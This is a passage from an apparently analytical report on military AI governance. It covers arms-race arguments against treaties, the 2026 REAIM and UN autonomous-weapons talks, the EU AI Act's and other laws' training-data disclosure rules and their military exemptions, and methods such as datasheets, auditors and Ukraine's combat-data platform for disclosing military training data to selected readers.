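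Inspection can't solve this, in their view, because AI gives inspectors little to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inventory would look the same either way. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and Soviet breaches of arms control agreements. A treaty can even help the cheater learn more, because the cheater keeps working on the weapon after the honest side stops. They add that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which shared nuclear technology for civilian use, sometimes helped countries build bombs. So they read China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation as a way for China to obtain technology and shape the rules. They want the United States to move as fast as possible instead of signing anything, and to deny chips, software,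 cloud computing and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The first reason is partly right. The lawsuit against the AI commission shows American courts enforcing openness on a national security body, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese privacy group winning the same case. But the commission met in private for a year before the ruling, and the court acted only because outsiders knew the commission existed and sued. Dodge and Hochberg write as though American institutions made cheating impossible, but nobody could sue over a secret weapons programme that no outsider knew about.

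The second reason depends on the technology. If China is behind in language models, a limit on those models would help China. If it is ahead in drones that fly beside fighter jets, as some American officials believe, the same reasoning implies that the United States should want a limit on those drones. Dodge and Hochberg would probably answer that China would break that limit too, in which case the argument for it depends on whether anyone would notice the violation.

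Dodge and Hochberg treat AI as one thing when they consider whether a treaty could be enforced, but some limits are easier to check than others. A state could easily break a limit on a drone's software unseen, but not a limit on where the drone flies. The article's own policy of keeping chips out of China also needs something like inspection. Dodge and Hochberg describe how restricted chips leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations looking for restricted chips through cloud services. They offer this as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but it is equally a problem for export controls. If officials can learn to track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could use some of the same tracking to check a treaty on computing power. Export controls do have one advantage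 over a treaty, since they don't need China's consent.

Even people who accept the premise of a race disagree about export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule controlling exports of AI technology two days before it was due to take effect, and said it would have stifled American innovation. Dodge and Hochberg want much stricter controls, also to stay ahead. Both positions start from the need to beat China, so that need isn't a reason to prefer either one.

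Dodge and Hochberg's argument, applied to training data, is strongest against an exchange of datasets with China. China could send selected or invented data and receive real data in return, and the Pentagon would struggle to tell. The argument doesn't apply to an American law that lets cleared American auditors see American data, because such a law requires nothing of China and gives it no information. They don't discuss laws of that kind.

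### The race as a reason for rules

Researchers who wanted to ban autonomous weapons were drawing the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In 2015 Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, led an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and by 2017 more than 20,000 people had signed it. That year the Future of Life Institute's 23 principles for AI included "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

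Walsh told Conn that he worried more about stupid machines than brilliant ones. He said that armed forces in a hurry would field weapons that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians, and that dictators could buy and hackers could take over. On this view, a rival's speed makes rules more urgent. The letter and the principle had no legal force. UN talks on autonomous weapons have continued since. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reported that a review conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 on two more years of work, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

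Two computer scientists whom Conn interviewed recognised early that a race could be hard to avoid. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that governments should avoid one but thought it much harder to say whether they could. Dan Weld of the University of Washington asked whose fault a race would be, and predicted that each side would deny racing, blame the other and say that it was only making its weapons more accurate. Such a dispute would be hard to settle, because training a weapon on new images of snow would make it both safer for civilians and more dangerous to a neighbour's tanks.

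#### Untested weapons lose wars

Another argument for rules appeals to officers who have little interest in arms control. A weapon that fails in battle doesn't help its owner, so a rule requiring tests makes an army stronger. In snow, only 11% of the vehicle recogniser's alerts were right, so an air force that fired a missile at every alert would waste about nine in ten.

This argument holds up against the objection that China would cheat. If testing improves a weapon, the United States gains by testing whether or not China does, and a Chinese army that skips its tests harms only itself. Hegseth would reply that a system that works most of the time now is better than one that works nearly always next year. That is sometimes true, especially for a country already at war. It is less convincing for a force at peace, which can test without losing battles, and it doesn't hold for faults that would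 do as much harm if left in place as the delay needed to fix them.

The argument covers only faults that hurt the army itself, a limit its supporters seldom mention. A force with plenty of missiles might not care that some hit lorries, and an army that counts civil defence workers as fighters may not see hitting them as a failure. Competition gives commanders much more reason to check whether a weapon hits its targets than whether they chose the right ones. Rules about labels and civilian harm therefore need other support, such as the law of war.

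#### Openness and fear

Work wanted secrecy to leave competitors wondering, but Branka Marijan thinks it makes them suspicious and leads them to build weapons. Both could be right about different countries at different times, because a much weaker rival may give up while one of similar strength may speed up.

Work's curtain hid what the weapons could do, whereas the exchanges Marijan proposes would cover how states control them. A government could therefore take part in those exchanges and still keep its weapons' capabilities secret.

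### The summit in A Coruña

Governments had a chance to promise exchanges of this kind in February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's 20 non-binding principles on the day. One principle concerns sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles.

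The number of countries endorsing the A Coruña declaration had risen to 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still without the United States or China. More than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 text and more than 60 the 2024 one. The United States endorsed both. Waldersee reports that China endorsed neither, but Harjani and Liu report that it endorsed the 2023 text. A Coruña was the first REAIM summit to end without the endorsement of either country.

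Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. Harjani and Liu also point to worse relations between Washington and Beijing and to momentum lost when the summit was delayed from 2025. They don't accept that a parallel UN process drew countries away, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. The American withdrawal was no surprise, since Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had noted beforehand that the United States would not actively drive the discussions.

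Neither Washington nor Beijing gave Waldersee a reason for refusing, so it is a guess that either did so because of the race. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves when their adversaries would not. He also said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

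Several countries with dangerous rivals endorsed the text, which is evidence against the idea that such states can't commit to principles. Ukraine endorsed it while at war with Russia, a war in which both sides depend on drones. South Korea and Pakistan, which both have nuclear-armed neighbours they regard as enemies, also endorsed it. The evidence is limited because the promises committed governments to little. A government that must share information only where national security allows can share nothing and still keep its word.

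### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which both stayed out of the A Coruña text, have since agreed to hold talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese statement, which appears alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

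In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their AI talks to compare ways of testing and evaluating advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also expected the incident channel to help prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the speech, added that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So that autumn the administration used competition as a reason both to avoid rules at home and to talk to its competitor. These positions are consistent if the talks produce no rules that bind American companies.

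The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI always under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI but also called for caution, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) gives a similar account.

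The next day Bessent announced something more specific, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one television interview, he said both that Trump and Xi had agreed people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version is much weaker. A commander who personally launches a campaign satisfies it even if drones then choose a thousand targets by themselves, and the air force's recogniser could attack one lorry at a time without ever starting a major operation.

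Even the stronger version would be hard to check from outside, and Bessent described no way to do so. Dodge and Hochberg would say that China will ignore it. But a country may gain little by ignoring the weaker version, since few leaders want a machine to start a war. An agreement that neither side is much tempted to break can last without inspection, but for the same reason it may change very little.

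Neither the dialogue nor the agreement covers military training data. Bessent spoke of testing models "before their release", which fits commercial models better than weapons. If the exchange of testing methods happens at all, it would be the closest thing yet to the proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that governments share standards but not their data.

### Secrecy about data and limits on weapons

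During a conversation about chips and the American lead over China, Bessent was asked about the agreement on human involvement and said it had "nothing to do with competition". That can't be entirely true, because a rule about how armed forces may use AI affects how they compete. But he was making a distinction that people on both sides of the disclosure argument often miss. "We are in a race" can mean several things, and each is relevant to some measures but not others.

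| Claim about the race | Publishing details of the data | Showing the data to cleared auditors | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival would exploit what it reads | Counts against | No bearing, unless an auditor leaks | No bearing |
| A rival would secretly break any agreement | Counts against an exchange of data | No bearing | Counts against limits that are tempting to break and hard to check |
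| Delay would give a rival the lead | Little bearing | Counts against slow audits | Counts against limits that hold back a useful weapon |
| Frightened rivals rush weapons into service | Supports publishing general facts about testing and control | Little bearing, unless rivals hear of the audits | Supports limits that rivals can observe |

A government can therefore refuse to publish any of its training images and still promise never to let a drone attack without a person's approval. A rival that read the promise would learn nothing about where the drone's image recogniser fails. A government could also publish the datasheet for its anti-tank missile but refuse any limit on the missile's use, because it thinks the weapon is good and wants others to know it. Campaigners sometimes ask for both disclosure and limits on use, and officials sometimes answer the demand for limits with an argument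 about secrets, or the demand for disclosure with an argument about cheating.

The two kinds of measure overlap in places. A promise to use the recogniser only in tested conditions works as a domestic rule because auditors can check compliance against the datasheet and flight records. It would work poorly in a treaty because of the transparency–security trade-off, since the access other states need to verify compliance could also expose military secrets.

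Of the four claims, only the one about delay gives a defence ministry much reason to keep data from its own auditors, and the ministry can estimate the delay. Writing a datasheet for an already catalogued collection might take a few days, while gathering the missing pictures of snow would take a winter. Officials who cite the race when they object to writing a datasheet are usually thinking of the time needed to gather new data, which the auditor has not yet asked for.

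## What existing rules require and where they exempt the military

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a description of the models' training data. Armed forces have no comparable duty to the public. Most military rules on data create duties only to a force's own staff, and the few that mention outsiders let each government decide what to release.

### Civil laws on describing training data

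Article 53 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's template for this summary includes fields for the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material, but makers don't have to release any of the data.

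The maker must also keep records that are fuller than the public outline and close to a datasheet, including how it obtained and selected the data and how it looked for bias. It must show these records on request to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The Commission can fine a maker that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

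California's AB 2013, also from 2024, covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of examples, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law does not require developers to give regulators a fuller version, so outsiders have little means of checking the summary's accuracy.

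Neither of these duties would apply to the air force's vehicle recogniser even if it were a civilian product, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a generator of content. Article 10 of the AI Act is a closer fit. It will require makers of "high-risk" systems, which include some that police forces use, to choose data that suits the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. A company would struggle to meet that standard if it sold its product for northern winters and only 2% of its images showed snow. Under Article 74, the authorities that enforce the rule can demand full access to the training and test data. European law therefore already gives outside inspectors the access to some civilian products that campaigners want for weapons.

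Article 2 exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from all of these requirements. The exemption applies whoever uses the system, including a private contractor. In the Act's preamble, European lawmakers justified it by arguing that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. They did not cite the risk that a rival would exploit the data. Their reasoning depends on international law having rules about data, and so far it has very few.

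The exemption in AB 2013 is narrower. It covers a system "developed for national security, military, or defense purposes" that the developer makes available "only to a federal entity". A chatbot sold to the public is not exempt just because the Pentagon also uses it.

### When one model has civil and military customers

If a company sells a language model to the public in Europe and California, and an air force adapts it to summarise intelligence reports, the company must still publish summaries of the model's original training data. The air force does not have to disclose anything about the classified reports it used to adapt the model, because the resulting system has only a military use. A rival can therefore read an outline of the original data but learns nothing about the reports.

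The air force's lawyers can read the public summary too, and it may be the only account of the original data they have. It was meant mainly for people such as copyright holders, but it gives a military customer a starting point when its contract doesn't. The summary is too general to rule out poisoned examples, and the fuller records go to the AI Office, not to customers. Article 53 separately requires the maker to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits.

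A company could instead train a separate version only for armed forces. If only federal agencies can use it, AB 2013 doesn't apply. European law is less clear, because Article 2 excludes AI "systems" while Article 53 concerns "models". A general-purpose model sold only to defence ministries could therefore still need a public summary. But requiring one would arguably defeat the purpose of the exclusion, and this second reading seems more likely to prevail.

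The exclusion ends if the use changes. The preamble to the AI Act says that if anyone uses a military system for law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A police force that borrowed the army's face-recognition software would have to comply with the civil rules, and a regulator might then ask for the training data. No civil regulator would have the right to inspect the same software when it was used to identify people in a war.

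### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires that "relevant personnel" understand the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and documentation. An officer could use those words to ask for the recogniser's datasheet. But the department decides who is relevant, and the principle gives no rights to anyone outside the department. Congress and government auditors can investigate under their own powers, but they may find that nobody kept the documents.

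Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies these principles to weapons that use AI. The current version, from January 2023, requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The officials aren't required to publish anything. Some defensive weapons that a person supervises are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need but can't waive the separate legal review.

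Congress has some oversight of this. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell its defence committees when it changes the directive, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore learn that a weapon passed its review, but not whether the reviewers knew how few snow images the developers had used.

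The US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which is not legally binding, applies the same idea internationally. Its clause on data covers access only for each state's own defence personnel, so allies that endorsed the declaration have no right to inspect one another's data. The states also agreed to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate.

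NATO's members adopted six principles with their first AI strategy in October 2021. They agreed that AI applications would be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review of "sources", and that they would try to reduce bias in datasets. Checks may take place "at either a NATO and/or national level", so a member can do all of its checking itself. In 2022 the alliance set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice, but the board is part of NATO and lacks the powers of an outside inspector.

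The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers how teams manage data and record risks over a system's life, and makes a named senior officer responsible in each main part of the ministry. The directive again provides only for internal readers. Britain differs in also requiring its central government departments to publish records of certain algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The form has fields for the source, size and representativeness of the data behind a tool, so a completed form would make a decent public datasheet.

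The recording standard applies to tools that deal with the public directly or strongly influence decisions about them. Software that sorted the ministry's job applications could be covered, but the vehicle recogniser probably would not be. Departments can also withhold anything they could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 26 exempts information whose release would be likely to harm "the capability, effectiveness or security" of the armed forces.

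This is a better kind of exemption than the European one, because it depends on the harm a particular release would do. Officials could fairly refuse to reveal the 2% figure, but they would have more trouble explaining how an enemy could use the fact that a contractor labelled the images. Someone whose request the ministry refuses can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, who can overrule it. The data may still stay secret, but someone outside the ministry can examine its reason for refusing.

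### How traceability fell out of the Geneva text

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument", which might or might not become a treaty. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, mentioned data in only half a sentence, which said that states should take measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as much as possible. The draft did not require states to show each other any data, though it encouraged them to exchange their practices in legal reviews voluntarily, with regard for national security and commercial secrets.

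In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, urged the CCW's governmental experts to restore text on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It succeeded for a while, as the draft of July 2026 contained all four requirements, according to *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep them.

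At the final session, which began on 31 August, Britain's delegate said that engineers usually take "traceable" to mean that one can "track and reconstruct the lifecycle, data lineage, and decision logic" behind an AI system's outputs. She thought this was so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone. Her remarks are recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

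Explainability and traceability are less alike when applied to training data. An engineer might explain that the recogniser flagged a lorry because the long pipes on its back looked like launch tubes. Only a record of the data would show that a contractor's staff had labelled such lorries as rocket launchers for months. If the text had kept explainability and dropped traceability, a state could have complied without keeping the evidence an investigator would need to find that mistake.

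Ukraine faces a dangerous rival, but its delegate asked the group to strengthen the paragraphs on bias by changing "should" to "must". He argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law of war already requires, and that anyone responsible for using such a weapon must want it to be reliable. Mozambique also supported keeping the paragraphs and specifically mentioned bias in data.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to another United Nations transcript, he told delegates that some of them did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed terms in the law of war, so he had added an explanation of what the terms required. The next day Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the provisions on traceability and bias. The compromise failed, and Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations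 Growing* (2026) that the final text had lost all four terms, along with its references to the design and development of weapons. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

The loss of "design and development" matters most for training data, because people collect and label it during those stages. The clause on bias appears to remain, since Armenia's delegate welcomed its retention on 3 September and Human Rights Watch didn't list bias among the deletions. But a state could comply with such a clause in complete secrecy, and the text provides for no inspectors to check compliance. Even the December draft's provision on investigating possible violations called only for "internal mechanisms".

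One government, Türkiye, directly addressed the sharing of training data. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a third United Nations transcript. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. No draft had required states to share datasets, so the statement did not change the text, but Türkiye can cite it if future negotiators propose such a requirement.

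The report may nevertheless widen the range of software that lawyers have to review. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, examines the group's description of these weapons, which covers weapons and "technological components operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari thinks the looser wording could make a sensor or an analysis program part of a weapon simply because it can supply one with data.

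Suppose the air force connected its recogniser to a network that could fire a missile based on the recogniser's output without a person's approval. On Sari's reading, the recogniser might then need a weapons legal review, even if analysts usually checked each alert. A lawyer would have grounds to ask for the datasheet. Sari doubts that the drafters intended the rules to reach that far, and governments that dislike this reading will probably contest it.

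### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The experts' report went to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so the 70 could not outvote the rest. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate.

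Traceability could therefore return to the text by 2028, but the states that objected to it will still be taking part in the talks, and any of them can block consensus.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states can't stop a resolution there. It has dealt with autonomous weapons and with military AI in general in separate resolutions. It adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm institute's yearbook. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further text in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Red Cross described the text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

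Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers AI in the military domain, including decision-support systems that the Geneva group mostly leaves aside. The Assembly affirmed in the resolution that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which would include the collection of data. The secretary-general then published a first report, and in 2025 the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges during 2026. Bruun and colleagues describe many of these conversations as exploratory, focused more on terms and concerns than on remedies.

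General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and nobody checks whether a government's training data meets the law the Assembly affirmed. They are useful in practice because they bring in states that have not joined the convention. If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could contain strong rules on data, but the United States, China and Russia, whose data the debate is mostly about, would probably stay out.

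### The American defence bill for fiscal 2027

A binding American rule is closer to adoption than an international one, although it would do little about training data. Congress's annual defence authorization act sets policy for the Pentagon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. That version would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

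The bill would also require autonomous systems to keep "records of target selection data and logic". Those words most naturally cover operational data, such as what the sensors saw and why the software chose a target. After a strike, these records would help an investigator tell which image the recogniser had misread. Unless "logic" includes the model's history, the requirement wouldn't oblige anybody to keep the images and labels from which the model had learned the mistake. A collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would help more, because somebody might check the training labels if several units reported that lorries had been identified as rocket launchers.

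The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it could lack the staff to carry out the duty Congress gives it. The Arms Control Association mentions no public right to read the records or failure reports. It says the committee's text protects Americans from domestic surveillance less specifically than rival Democratic bills do.

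Congress deals with civilian-harm reports separately. The defence act for fiscal 2018 introduced an annual report to lawmakers on civilian casualties, but that did not give them the findings on Minab. Proposals to force the release of such investigations were still unsettled in late November. To work, such a law would need a deadline that the Pentagon could not extend on its own.

None of this is law yet. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still combining the House and Senate texts, and that Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to be settled at the same time as defence spending.

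The bills lapse if the current Congress doesn't finish them before the new one meets on 3 January 2027. That might not hurt the AI provisions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed co-sponsored the bill that supplied most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons.

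### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Duty concerning data | Who may see it | Exemption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (law) | Publish a summary of training content and keep fuller records | Public for the summary, AI Office for the records | Systems with exclusively military, defence or national-security uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (law, for high-risk systems) | Use data suited to the setting of use | Regulators, who can demand the full datasets | The same exclusion |
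| California AB 2013 (law) | Post a summary of datasets | Public | Defence systems available only to federal bodies |
| US "traceable" principle (policy) | Keep data sources auditable | "Relevant personnel" | No right for outsiders |
| Directive 3000.09 (policy) | Apply the AI principles, test and review weapons | Officials, with periodic reports on approvals to Congress | Some defensive weapons, and waivers for urgent need |
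| Political Declaration (voluntary) | Keep data sources auditable | Each state's own defence personnel | Each state decides what to release |
| NATO principles (policy) | Allow review of sources and reduce bias in datasets | National or NATO reviewers | Members can do all checking at home |
| UK JSP 936 (policy) | Manage and document data | Ministry staff | Public algorithm records can omit information that would harm the forces |
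| Geneva experts' report (not binding) | Reduce bias | Nobody outside the state | Traceability and development removed |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (not binding) | Follow international law throughout the life cycle | Nobody in particular | No means of checking |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill (pending) | Keep records of target-selection data and logic | Operators and commanders for monitoring data, with wider access unsettled | Training data not named |

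## Ways of disclosing part of the data to some readers

Governments can show parts of a training dataset to selected people without publishing it. Some methods need only a form and a locked room, while others rely on cryptography that no armed force is publicly known to have applied to a weapon.

### Datasheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in their 2018 paper *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even simple components come with a sheet stating their operating limits. The questions in a datasheet fall under seven headings. The table gives invented answers for the air force's vehicle recogniser.

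| Heading | Entry for the recogniser |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Finding military vehicles from drones, paid for by the air force |
| Composition | 100,000 images, 80% summer desert, 2% snow, 18% other, with counts for each vehicle type |
| Collection | The air force's own drones, two camera models, dates and viewing angles |
| Cleaning and labelling | A contractor labelled the images. Two people labelled one image in ten and disagreed on 4% of those. A technician discarded 6,000 low-contrast pictures |
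| Uses | Daytime search in open desert, with no reliable test in snow or towns |
| Distribution | Operators, testers, auditors, allies who fly the drones |
| Maintenance | Version 14, retrained monthly, with a log of changes and a contact for reporting errors |

The dataset has few pictures of snow, according to the composition entry, and the cleaning entry may show why. If many of the 6,000 pictures discarded in cleaning showed snow, the air force could recover them from its archive instead of waiting for winter to take new ones.

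A datasheet is still only a claim by the people who built the dataset. Software can count the images from each camera, so those entries are hard to get wrong. The entries on labelling depend on what the team noticed, so a mistake that all the labellers shared would not appear. The sheet also goes out of date when engineers retrain the model, unless the drone's software blocks any version without a matching sheet.

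### Auditors, inspectors general and closed hearings

A cleared auditor can check the datasheet against the images. A random sample of 500 would probably miss all 50 mislabelled pipe lorries. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to check about 5,800 images, which would take 16 hours at ten seconds each, or two to three working days. The auditor would need access to the whole collection and some way of knowing what the lorries really were, such as photographs from the ground.

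Who employs an auditor matters as much as what the auditor can see. In 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine safety at American nuclear weapons plants. Its staff hold clearances and can see secret work, but the board publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The board can't order a plant to change anything. A similar board for military AI could publicly recommend withdrawing version 14 of the recogniser without revealing where that version fails.

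Inspectors general have wider powers to demand documents, and the Pentagon's inspector general found the missing tests for the Army's headset. But they usually investigate after a purchase, and they depend on the government they inspect. American law lets the defense secretary stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it, although Congress then receives notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

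In a closed hearing, legislators usually hear officials describe a system and see a few documents. They can't check the description unless cleared staff have examined the data beforehand. They also aren't allowed to repeat what they hear. In 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans, but they couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. A committee could likewise learn that an army's labels counted rescue workers as fighters and be unable to tell the public. Agreeing on a public summary before the hearing would give its members something they could say.

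### Contract terms

Buyers who want a supplier's data have to ask for it before they sign the contract. Under American purchasing rules, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid to develop the product, so a company that built a recogniser with its own money starts with a strong claim to keep the details private. A useful contract would require a datasheet for every version, inspection at the supplier's premises and notice of each retraining. It would also require the supplier to leave a sealed copy of the data with a third party, who would open it if the system were suspected of failing or the company went bankrupt.

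Such contract terms show the buyer only what the supplier recorded. They fail if the supplier's labelling subcontractors refuse to cooperate, or if the buyer needs the product too badly to insist. An armed force has more bargaining power when it owns data that suppliers want, as Ukraine's does.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI on the country's combat data. He had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. The defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, the platform he promised. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA, the army's battle-management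 system.

The rules come from a cabinet resolution of March 2026, summarised in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters. Companies may use the platform to train and test models, but the resolution forbids access that would let them extract, copy or transfer the data. Each company signs an agreement covering confidentiality, how the ministry will monitor its access, and liability for breaches. Applicants must show that they have no ties to Russia and are under no sanctions. Foreign defence ministries can join too, except those of Russia, countries under certain EU restrictions, tax havens on a Ukrainian list, and countries with weak controls on money laundering.

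Britain signed up on 24 August through a declaration that is not legally binding, as Hromadske's *Ukraine, UK team up to develop AI-powered military technology* notes. In return, Britain offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that up to a dozen British firms could apply. The Ukrainian ministry told her that it anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people who are still fighting. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) reported a Danish agreement on 17 November. Britain was the first ally to join the platform, but German partners had already been promised DELTA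 data in April, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.

Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, relaying a New York Times report, says that access to the videos is free but companies must license to the Ukrainian army whatever they build. The companies train their models in a sealed computing environment. 24 Kanal's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* says the archive is stored on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use it.

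These terms address most of the objections to sharing training data, because Ukraine chooses the readers, keeps the files and gets something in return. But finished models leave the platform inside drones that can crash behind Russian lines, and a model may reveal some of its training examples. The platform also does not hold all the footage from the war. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American labelling company, is adding labelled Ukrainian drone video to the collections it provides to government and commercial partners.

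Keeping the source files closed protects the data but also makes it harder for an ally to check. A British firm that can't open the files can't look for pipe lorries labelled as rocket launchers, and neither can the lawyer who reviews its weapon. The published terms cover secrecy, eligibility and licences, and no account of them mentions a datasheet or a right to inspect labels. A defence source told Janes (2026) that the uses Britain is already considering include decision support and target identification, in which labels matter a great deal.

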